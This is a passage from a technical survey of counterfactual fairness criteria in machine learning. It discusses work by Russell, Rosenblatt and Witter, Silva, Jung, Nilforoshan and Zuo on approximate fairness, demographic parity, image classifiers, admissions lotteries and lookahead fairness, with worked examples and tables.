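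Rho and colleagues also conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race, which follows from the same graph. But they explain elsewhere that racial bias among judges could affect a defendant's criminal record. Adding an arrow from race to prior offences would represent that bias and could reverse the conclusion.

The intervals for age and sex show more clearly how much precision is lost when causes are hidden. For age, the interval is 42 points wide for the direct effect and 58 points wide for the spurious effect. The direct effect appears to lower older defendants' scores, but when Rho and colleagues measured it in the other direction, their interval of −23.5 to 0.1 just included zero. For sex, the two intervals that are not exactly zero still include it, so the data do not show which route produces the gap.

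These intervals also differ from the bounds of Wu and colleagues because they cover only the middle 95% of the samples, which can leave out models that fit the data well. Where the data cannot distinguish between models, the sampler's starting assumptions determine how often each one appears, and more data would not correct this. An auditor who needs a worst-case guarantee should use the extremes, which Rho and colleagues suggest approximating with the smallest and largest sampled values.

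### Being nearly fair under several models

Experts may disagree about which of a few specific causal models is right. A developer can then train one predictor to be approximately fair under all of them, as Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) do in *When Worlds Collide*.

Exact fairness under every model is usually too strict. Suppose one expert believes being a local adds 0.2 to income, while another believes it adds 0.4. A linear predictor has the form β(I − cN), where I is income and N is 1 for locals. If a local had been an immigrant, the prediction would have changed by β(c − 0.2) under the first model and β(c − 0.4) under the second. Both changes are zero only if β is zero, so the predictor would have to give everyone the same prediction.

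Russell and colleagues instead allow a small change, ε. A predictor f satisfies their criterion if, under each model and for every person,

P(|f(X_{A←a}, a) − f(X_{A←a′}, a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ.

If a person's record determines the background variables exactly, δ is zero and the two predictions must be within ε of each other. Otherwise, δ is the maximum allowed probability that they differ by more than ε.

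In the example, setting c to 0.3 makes the size of the change 0.1β under both models. If ε is 0.05, β can be at most 0.5, so the predictor can respond to income only half as strongly as it would with β = 1. If a third expert believes nationality has no effect on income, the best c is 0.2 and β can be at most 0.25. Each added model that widens the range leaves less room for accurate prediction.

Averaging two predictors that are each fair under one model can produce a predictor that is fair under neither. The average of I − 0.2N and I − 0.4N, for example, is I − 0.3N, which changes by 0.1 under both models and exceeds the limit. Russell and colleagues reject averaging for this reason.

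To train the predictor, they add a counterfactual penalty for each model, which applies only when the two predictions differ by more than ε. They then choose the smallest penalty weight that satisfies the criterion for 95% of people under both models, although the definition requires it for everyone.

They tested the method on Black and white law students with two of Kusner and colleagues' models, one with a latent knowledge variable and one with separate error terms. As ε shrank, the prediction error rose from near that of an unconstrained predictor towards that of a predictor that gives everyone the same grade. They also tested it on the Florida court records, with two models that differed in some of their arrows. There, even predictors with a small δ were clearly more accurate than a constant one, and they approached the unconstrained predictors' accuracy as ε grew. A simple linear predictor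 matched a neural network only under looser limits, such as ε = 0.13 and δ = 0.5. A δ of 0.5 allows up to half of a person's possible counterfactual predictions to differ by more than ε.

A NIPS reviewer of *When Worlds Collide* (2017) objected that the developer still needs a list of fully specified models, including their equations, which discovery algorithms do not supply. The guarantee covers only the models on that list. In the example with two experts, the predictor 0.5(I − 0.3N) stays within the limit if the true effect of nationality is between 0.2 and 0.4. But if nationality has no effect and family wealth explains the whole gap, the prediction changes by 0.15, three times the limit. A developer should therefore include the most extreme models that experts consider plausible, not just the most likely ones.

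## What the criteria imply for group rates and for outcomes

Counterfactual fairness compares two versions of the same person. Even if a developer trusts her causal model and her predictor is counterfactually fair under it, she cannot tell directly from the definition whether groups will receive favourable predictions at the same rate, or whether decisions based on those predictions will benefit people.

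### Whether counterfactual fairness reduces to demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness, though defined causally, is basically equivalent to demographic parity, one of the simplest fairness criteria. They offer two theorems, one for each direction of the equivalence.

The first theorem is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. It assumes that the background variables U are independent of the protected attribute A. The proof amounts to this:

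1. Average the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in group a. Their predictions have the same distribution as they would have if all these people had been in group a′.
2. U has the same distribution in both groups. So if the members of group a had been in group a′, their predictions would have had the same distribution as those of the people who are actually in a′.
3. The actual predictions in the two groups therefore have the same distribution.

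The second theorem is that a developer can trivially turn any predictor with demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. She treats the predictor's output as her estimate of a latent variable and defines a new predictor that returns this variable, so everyone receives the same prediction as before. Parity makes the variable independent of A, and if she changes A while holding the variable fixed, the prediction stays the same.

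Silva replies that the first theorem holds only for certain causal graphs and that the second is false.

Counterfactual fairness doesn't imply parity when a predictor uses something that is associated with A but not caused by it. In the version of the tax example where family wealth affects both nationality and income, a classifier that flags incomes below 0.75 is counterfactually fair, because changing people's nationality wouldn't change their incomes. Yet it flags one of the five locals in the earlier table and four of the five immigrants. Path-specific fairness doesn't imply parity either, because it allows A to affect the prediction along some paths.

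Silva objects that the "latent variable" in the second theorem is only a new name for the predictor's output. A background variable in a causal model helps determine what a person's record would have been in the other group, and the renamed output carries no such information.

His counterexample uses the same kind of model as the earlier variation on Bob's income. Let X₀ be the test score a person would get in group 0 and X₁ the score the same person would get in group 1. Each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is ρ = 0.5, and both are independent of the person's actual group. The predictor standardises each score by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Scores in each group already have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the prediction equals the score. Predictions therefore have the same distribution in both groups,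 so demographic parity holds.

A person in group 0 with a score of 1 gets a prediction of 1. Given X₀ = x, her score in group 1, X₁, is normal with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.5, her prediction in group 1 would have come from a distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, so there is about a 72% chance that it would have been lower. (Silva's illustration sets the means at 1, but his formula is for means of 0.) A person in group 0 with a score of −1 would have had an average prediction of −0.5 in group 1. These gains and losses cancel, so they don't appear in the group rates.

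As in Bob's case, the predictor is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1, which no data can show.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Rosenblatt and Witter say they consider a developer who has only a predictor and is free to build any causal model. A version of their theorem holds there, because for any predictor with parity, some causal model fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually fair. In the Gaussian example, it is the model with ρ = 1. Silva points out that somebody else can usually find another model that fits the data equally well and makes the same predictor unfair. A developer who chooses the causal model after the predictor can therefore certify any predictor with parity as counterfactually fair, but the certificate is no evidence about what would have happened to real people.

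Silva accepts that strong causal assumptions can make parity sufficient. If X = A + U, and U has the same distribution in every group, then a linear predictor that uses X and has parity must be a function of X − A, which is U. Even then, the predictor must be linear. If U is distributed symmetrically around zero, a predictor that outputs U in one group and −U in the other has parity, but almost everyone's prediction would change if their group did.

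### Fair algorithms against simple benchmarks

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared the law-school predictors of Kusner and colleagues with two simple benchmarks that adjust ordinary grades or predictions to equalise the groups. The first uses standard deviations, so a student one standard deviation above her group's average gets a value one standard deviation above the overall average. The second uses ranks, so a student at the 70th percentile of her group gets the value at the 70th percentile of all students.

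They divided the students into four groups by race and sex and used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the predictions together and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would explain. A small p-value is evidence against demographic parity.

| Predictor | Error (RMSE) | p-value for equal ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.881 | Below 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |
| Race and sex left out | 0.933 | Below 10⁻⁴⁷ |
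| Level 2 (inferred knowledge) | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Level 3 (residuals) | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Benchmark, standard deviations | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Benchmark, ranks | 0.921 | 0.998 |

Rosenblatt and Witter conclude that the benchmarks beat all three existing algorithms on fairness, accuracy and speed, but they are wrong about accuracy, since Level 3 has a lower error than either benchmark. Rosenblatt and Witter also label the second row "Level 1", although Kusner and colleagues' Level 1 drops every descendant of race and sex. Silva finds the substitution puzzling. The benchmarks enforce parity, so they were bound to pass a test of parity, and the comparison can't show whether they are counterfactually fair.

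The failure of Level 3 is the more useful finding because it exposes a mistake in the causal model. By the first theorem, if the background variables are independent of race and sex, a counterfactually fair predictor must have parity, and the Level 3 predictor does not. The mistake seems to lie in the residuals, which the model treats as errors independent of race and sex. Data can test this part of the model's assumption, and they reject it. The groups' LSAT residuals clearly differ in rank (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸), and their GPA residuals differ somewhat (p ≈ 0.013).

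Rosenblatt and Witter then looked at how each algorithm ordered 40 randomly chosen Black men. The benchmarks kept the full model's order by design, but the predictors of Kusner and colleagues each changed it in a different way. Rosenblatt and Witter propose that a fair algorithm should preserve the order within each group, because people will find such an algorithm easier to trust.

Silva does not find the change in order alarming, because the predictors use different information and first-year law grades are hard to predict from any of it. The order from an ordinary regression also matched the order of the students' actual grades poorly, which weakens the case for keeping the regression's order. Preserving the original order makes an algorithm easier to explain, but the explanation will not be reassuring if that order was partly due to bias.

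### Image classifiers that pass one test and fail the other

Studies of tabular data had found that counterfactually fair models also tend to treat groups equally. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found that this tendency does not hold for photographs. They measured group fairness by *equalised odds*, which extends equality of opportunity to every outcome. Among people with the same true label, each prediction must be equally common in both groups.

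Nobody can photograph the same person as both a man and a woman, so the researchers made counterfactual photographs with an image-editing model. They edited features such as facial hair and jawline in faces from two collections, CelebA and LFW. Five people checked each pair, and the researchers kept 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA and 144 of 632 from LFW. Five other people judged that the edit had changed the apparent sex correctly in more than 96% of the remaining pairs and had preserved hair colour and smiling in about 94% to 96%.

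The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in CelebA and smiling in LFW. The table includes ordinary training, *counterfactual pairing* and the researchers' own method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*. Counterfactual pairing penalises differences between a network's responses to the original and edited photographs. The gap is the largest percentage-point difference between the sexes in how often people with the same true label receive a given prediction.

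| Training | CelebA switch rate | CelebA gap | LFW switch rate | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 | 18.1% | 7.7 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.5% | 51.0 | 9.2% | 8.7 |
| Distillation | 4.4% | 13.2 | 7.9% | 1.9 |

Pairing made the classifiers much less sensitive to the edits, but the gaps between the sexes stayed about the same or grew slightly.

A counterfactually fair classifier can still have unequal group rates. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features that are correlated with the sensitive attribute but not caused by it, and their example is hair length. A classifier might recognise blond hair in 90% of blond people with long hair and 50% of those with short hair, whatever their sex. Editing a face from female to male without changing the hair doesn't change the prediction, so the classifier is counterfactually fair. But if 80% of blond women and 20% of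 blond men have long hair, it recognises blond hair in 82% of the blond women and 58% of the blond men.

Their theorem limits this gap, for a counterfactually fair classifier, to the largest change in the prediction that the correlated feature could cause by itself, averaged over the other relevant parts of the image. In the example, the limit is 40 points and the actual gap is 24. The gap would be zero if the classifier ignored hair length.

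To test the explanation, Jung and colleagues edited the hair length in CelebA photographs. This changed 15.3% of predictions by the ordinary classifier and 20.4% by the classifier with pairing. They suspect that a network that can no longer use one easy clue relies more on the next. Their distillation method therefore uses the ordinary classifier as a "teacher". It averages the teacher's internal vectors for the original and edited photographs, and trains a new network to produce that average for both. Editing hair length changed 10.9% of the new network's predictions. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1% on CelebA and from 90.9% to 89.3% on LFW.

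On artificial images with correlations set by the researchers, a teacher that depended less on the correlated feature gave its student a smaller gap. The gap was 12.7 points with a teacher that learned by pairing and 4.0 points with one trained on data without the correlation.

Whether these classifiers count as counterfactually fair depends on what "sex" means. Jung and colleagues define it as visible traits such as a beard, and a beard does not cause short hair. But many men wear their hair short because they are men in a society where that is the custom. If the protected attribute is a person's sex and not their visible traits, it partly causes hair length, so a proper counterfactual photograph would often change the hair too. The classifier in the example would then fail both tests.

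### Rules that every stakeholder would reject

Colleges and lenders care about more than equal rates. Nilforoshan and colleagues asked what happens when an institution's decisions must satisfy a causal definition of fairness. They sorted these definitions into two families.

One family of criteria is based on how a decision would affect people's outcomes. Let Y(1) be whether an applicant would graduate if the college admitted her. *Counterfactual equalised odds* requires the college to admit the same share of each racial group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not. *Principal fairness* also takes account of Y(0), whether she would graduate, perhaps from another college, if this one rejected her. *Counterfactual predictive parity* requires that, among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted be the same in each group.

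The other family asks what the protected attribute does to the decision, and it includes counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness.

To judge the resulting rules, Nilforoshan and colleagues imagine stakeholders who value each admission by

u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ · 1[applicant belongs to the target group].

The last factor is 1 for members of an under-represented group and 0 for everyone else. The stakeholders disagree about λ, the weight on diversity, but nobody's λ is negative. A rule is *strongly Pareto dominated* if the college could adopt another rule that uses no more places and that every stakeholder prefers.

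Suppose a rule rejects an applicant with an 80% chance of graduating and admits someone from the same racial group with a 60% chance. Swapping them raises the expected number of graduates by 0.2 and leaves diversity unchanged, so every stakeholder prefers the swap. A rule that cannot be improved this way must set a cut-off for each group, admitting everyone above it and nobody below it. With two groups and a fixed number of places, the college can choose only one cut-off, because that choice determines the other.

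Counterfactual equalised odds imposes two conditions, one for the applicants who would graduate and one for those who would not. The college can adjust its one number to meet the first condition, but meeting the second as well requires a coincidence that a slight change in the population would destroy. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that if somebody picked the population's characteristics at random, the chance of such a coincidence would be zero. In almost every population, then, any rule that satisfies counterfactual equalised odds, principal fairness or path-specific fairness (which includes counterfactual fairness) is strongly dominated.

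Counterfactual predictive parity is less demanding, and some efficient rules satisfy it. But Nilforoshan and colleagues show that no efficient rule does in a common case, where the target group has a lower average chance of graduating and the chances in both groups follow beta distributions with the same concentration. Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

### How admissions become a lottery

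For counterfactual fairness the result is starker. Let d(x) be the chance of admission for an applicant with record x. The criterion requires d(x) to equal the average chance she would have had in the other group, over all the records she might have had there:

d(x) = Σ_{x′} d(x′) · P(record would have been x′ in the other group | x).

Suppose that a record consists of race and a test score, and that any applicant might have had any score in the other group. The argument then takes three steps:

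1. Find the record with the highest chance of admission. Say that it belongs to group 0 and the chance is 90%.
2. The average over this applicant's possible records in group 1 must also be 90%. No record has a chance above 90%, so every record in group 1 must have a chance of exactly 90%.
3. Take anyone else in group 0. All her possible records in group 1 have a chance of 90%, so hers must be 90% too.

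Everyone has the same chance of admission, whatever their score. If the college adds age to the record and age has no causal connection to race, the rule may depend on age, but it must still ignore the test score.

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a simulated pool of 100,000 applicants competing for 50,000 places. A third of the applicants belong to the target group, which has fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect academic preparation, and both affect the test score. The simulation's equations imply average scores of 60 in the larger group and 51 in the target group. An applicant's chance of graduating depends on preparation, which the college can't see, and on whether the college admits them.

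For each definition, they computed the best rule that satisfies it, with λ = 1/4. In every case, another rule would have produced both more graduates and more admissions from the target group. Under counterfactual fairness, the best rule is a lottery that gives everyone a 50% chance of admission, and the target group gets about 16,700 places. The college could produce more graduates by keeping the same number of places for each group but giving them to that group's highest scorers. It could then give the target group a few more places and still produce more graduates than the lottery.

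The researchers report the same lottery for a path-specific rule that forbids only the route from race through education to the test score. This seems too strong, because their worked definition does not restrict the direct arrow from race to the decision, so separate lotteries with different odds for each group should also satisfy the rule.

### Where the lottery argument stops

The second step fails if only some scores were possible for an applicant in the other group. Suppose that belonging to the target group lowers every applicant's score by 9 points. Each record then has only one counterfactual version. A college with cut-offs of 60 for the larger group and 51 for the target group is counterfactually fair, because every applicant would get the same decision in either group. For example, an applicant from the target group who scores 53 would have scored 62 in the larger group, and would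 be admitted in both cases.

The broader theorem about dominated rules doesn't cover this case either. It requires that no exact formula link a person's prospects in one group to their prospects in the other, but a constant shift is such a formula. The offset cut-offs also rank applicants properly within each group, so they can be efficient.

Nilforoshan and colleagues consider constant shifts unusual, because race probably affects test scores in complicated ways that differ between people. The law-school residual model assumes such a shift. If race and sex changed everyone's LSAT score by a fixed amount, and the groups were otherwise alike, the residuals would have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt and Witter's test suggests that the distributions differ.

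So counterfactual fairness allows sensible admissions under a convenient but doubtful assumption. Under more realistic assumptions, its exact form may permit little except a lottery. This is an argument for the approximate versions, which let a prediction change slightly between the actual and counterfactual worlds.

### Which preferences the result takes for granted

One reply is that a rule is "dominated" only relative to a chosen set of preferences. In the admissions example, all the stakeholders rank applicants within a group the same way, by how likely each applicant is to graduate if admitted.

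That ranking is open to question. In the simulation, an applicant with a preparation level of 3 has a 95% chance of graduating if the college admits her and 92% if it doesn't. For an applicant with a level of 0, the chances are 50% and 38%. Someone who wants the college to admit the people it would help most would prefer the second applicant. The theorem requires only that stakeholders share a ranking within each group, so it would still apply if they all ranked applicants by benefit, but not if some ranked them by benefit and others by success.

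It also doesn't cover a person who cares about the procedure itself. She may believe that no applicant should lose a place because their race lowered their test score, even if the college ends up with fewer graduates. Showing that another rule produces more graduates doesn't show that she should prefer it. Still, a defender of the lottery has to explain to the target group why a rule meant to protect them gives them fewer places and fewer degrees than they could have had.

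Silva does not discuss this result, but he says it is a misunderstanding to expect counterfactual fairness alone to deliver Pareto-optimal allocations. In his view, counterfactual fairness restricts the information on which a prediction is based. A college can then combine the predictions with other aims, such as a minimum intake of students from some background.

The lottery argument still applies when we separate predictions from decisions. The same three steps work with a predicted grade in place of the chance of admission. If any record was possible in the other group, the only counterfactually fair prediction a college can compute from the record is the same grade for everyone. A predictor with direct access to U would avoid this, but colleges only have records. The same difficulty appeared in the last step of FairLearning, which averages over the possible values of U.

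Nilforoshan and colleagues would rather have institutions use causal reasoning to predict each policy's consequences and include any preference for diversity in the objective. They acknowledge that this requires estimating the effects of the decisions and agreeing on how much each consequence matters.

### Fairness in what happens afterwards

Silva worries about fair predictions when disadvantage persists. A college may admit an applicant whose disadvantage held down her grades, but the same disadvantage can make her more likely to fail after she arrives. He suggests that institutions share the burden of failure, for example through public funds for borrowers or easy transfers between degree programmes.

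Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, build the later outcome into the criterion. (Zhiqun Zuo, the first author, is not the Aoqi Zuo who led the work on partly known graphs.) Let Y′ be a person's outcome after she has responded to the model. *Lookahead counterfactual fairness* requires that, given her actual record, Y′ have the same distribution as it would if she had belonged to any other group.

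The formula is the one for counterfactual fairness with the future outcome Y′ in place of the prediction Ŷ, but the two requirements can conflict. Suppose an applicant could repay a loan, but could not have done so had she belonged to another group. A counterfactually fair lender that approves her must also approve her in the counterfactual world, where she would default and damage her credit record.

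Zuo and colleagues assume that people respond by changing their background variables in whatever direction raises the prediction:

U′ = U + η × (the rate at which the prediction rises with U),

where η measures how much effort people can make. If a predictor depends only on U, it gives a person the same incentive in both worlds, so she improves by the same amount in both. When A adds a fixed amount to the outcome, the gap between the two worlds remains exactly as it was.

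To close the gap, the predictor has to give a stronger incentive in the world where the person is worse off. Zuo and colleagues do this with a term based on the square of her counterfactual outcome, the one she would have had in the other group. Suppose that Y = U + 2A, that η = 1, and that the predictor is half the square of the counterfactual outcome. Take a person with U = 1:

| | In group 0 | In group 1 |
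|---|---|---|
| Outcome now | 1 | 3 |
| Counterfactual outcome | 3 | 1 |
| Improvement in response to the model | 3 | 1 |
| Outcome afterwards | 4 | 4 |

The developer can add a multiple of the counterfactual outcome and any function of U to make the predictions more accurate. These terms change the incentives equally in both worlds, so the later outcomes still match. However, the predictor generally violates ordinary counterfactual fairness, since its predictions in the two worlds differ (here they are 4.5 and 0.5).

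Giving the squared term less than its full weight narrows the gap without closing it, and half the full weight halves the gap. These exact results hold for linear causal models. For some non-linear models, Zuo and colleagues prove only that the gap shrinks.

They tested the method on the law-school data with sex as the protected attribute. They set η to 10 and assumed that students respond by changing their knowledge, the latent variable in Kusner and colleagues' Level 2 model.

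| Predictor | Mean squared error | Gap in later grades |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.393 | 0.026 |
| Counterfactually fair | 0.496 | 0.026 |
| Lookahead, half weight | 0.493 | 0.013 |
| Lookahead, full weight | 0.529 | 0.000 |

The last column does little more than confirm the algebra, because the researchers calculated the later grades from the same equations they used to design the predictor. The original gap was also tiny on the grade scale of −4 to 4, because sex has little influence on grades in this model. Removing the gap raised the squared error by about a third compared with the unconstrained predictor. The errors of the three fair predictors are too close to rank, as each varied by about 0.05 between runs.

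In artificial data with a large gap of 1.296, the full-weight predictor removed the gap. Its error was 0.064, compared with 0.520 for the counterfactually fair predictor and 0.036 for the unconstrained one. The full-weight predictor could be more accurate than the counterfactually fair one because the counterfactual outcome contains information about the person's group.

No student in the law-school data saw a prediction, so the response rule is a guess. Some real applicants would study harder after a discouraging prediction, and others would give up. A school could measure how predictions affect grades by showing them to a random half of its students and comparing the two halves' later grades. It would still have to assume how each student would have responded if her sex had been different.
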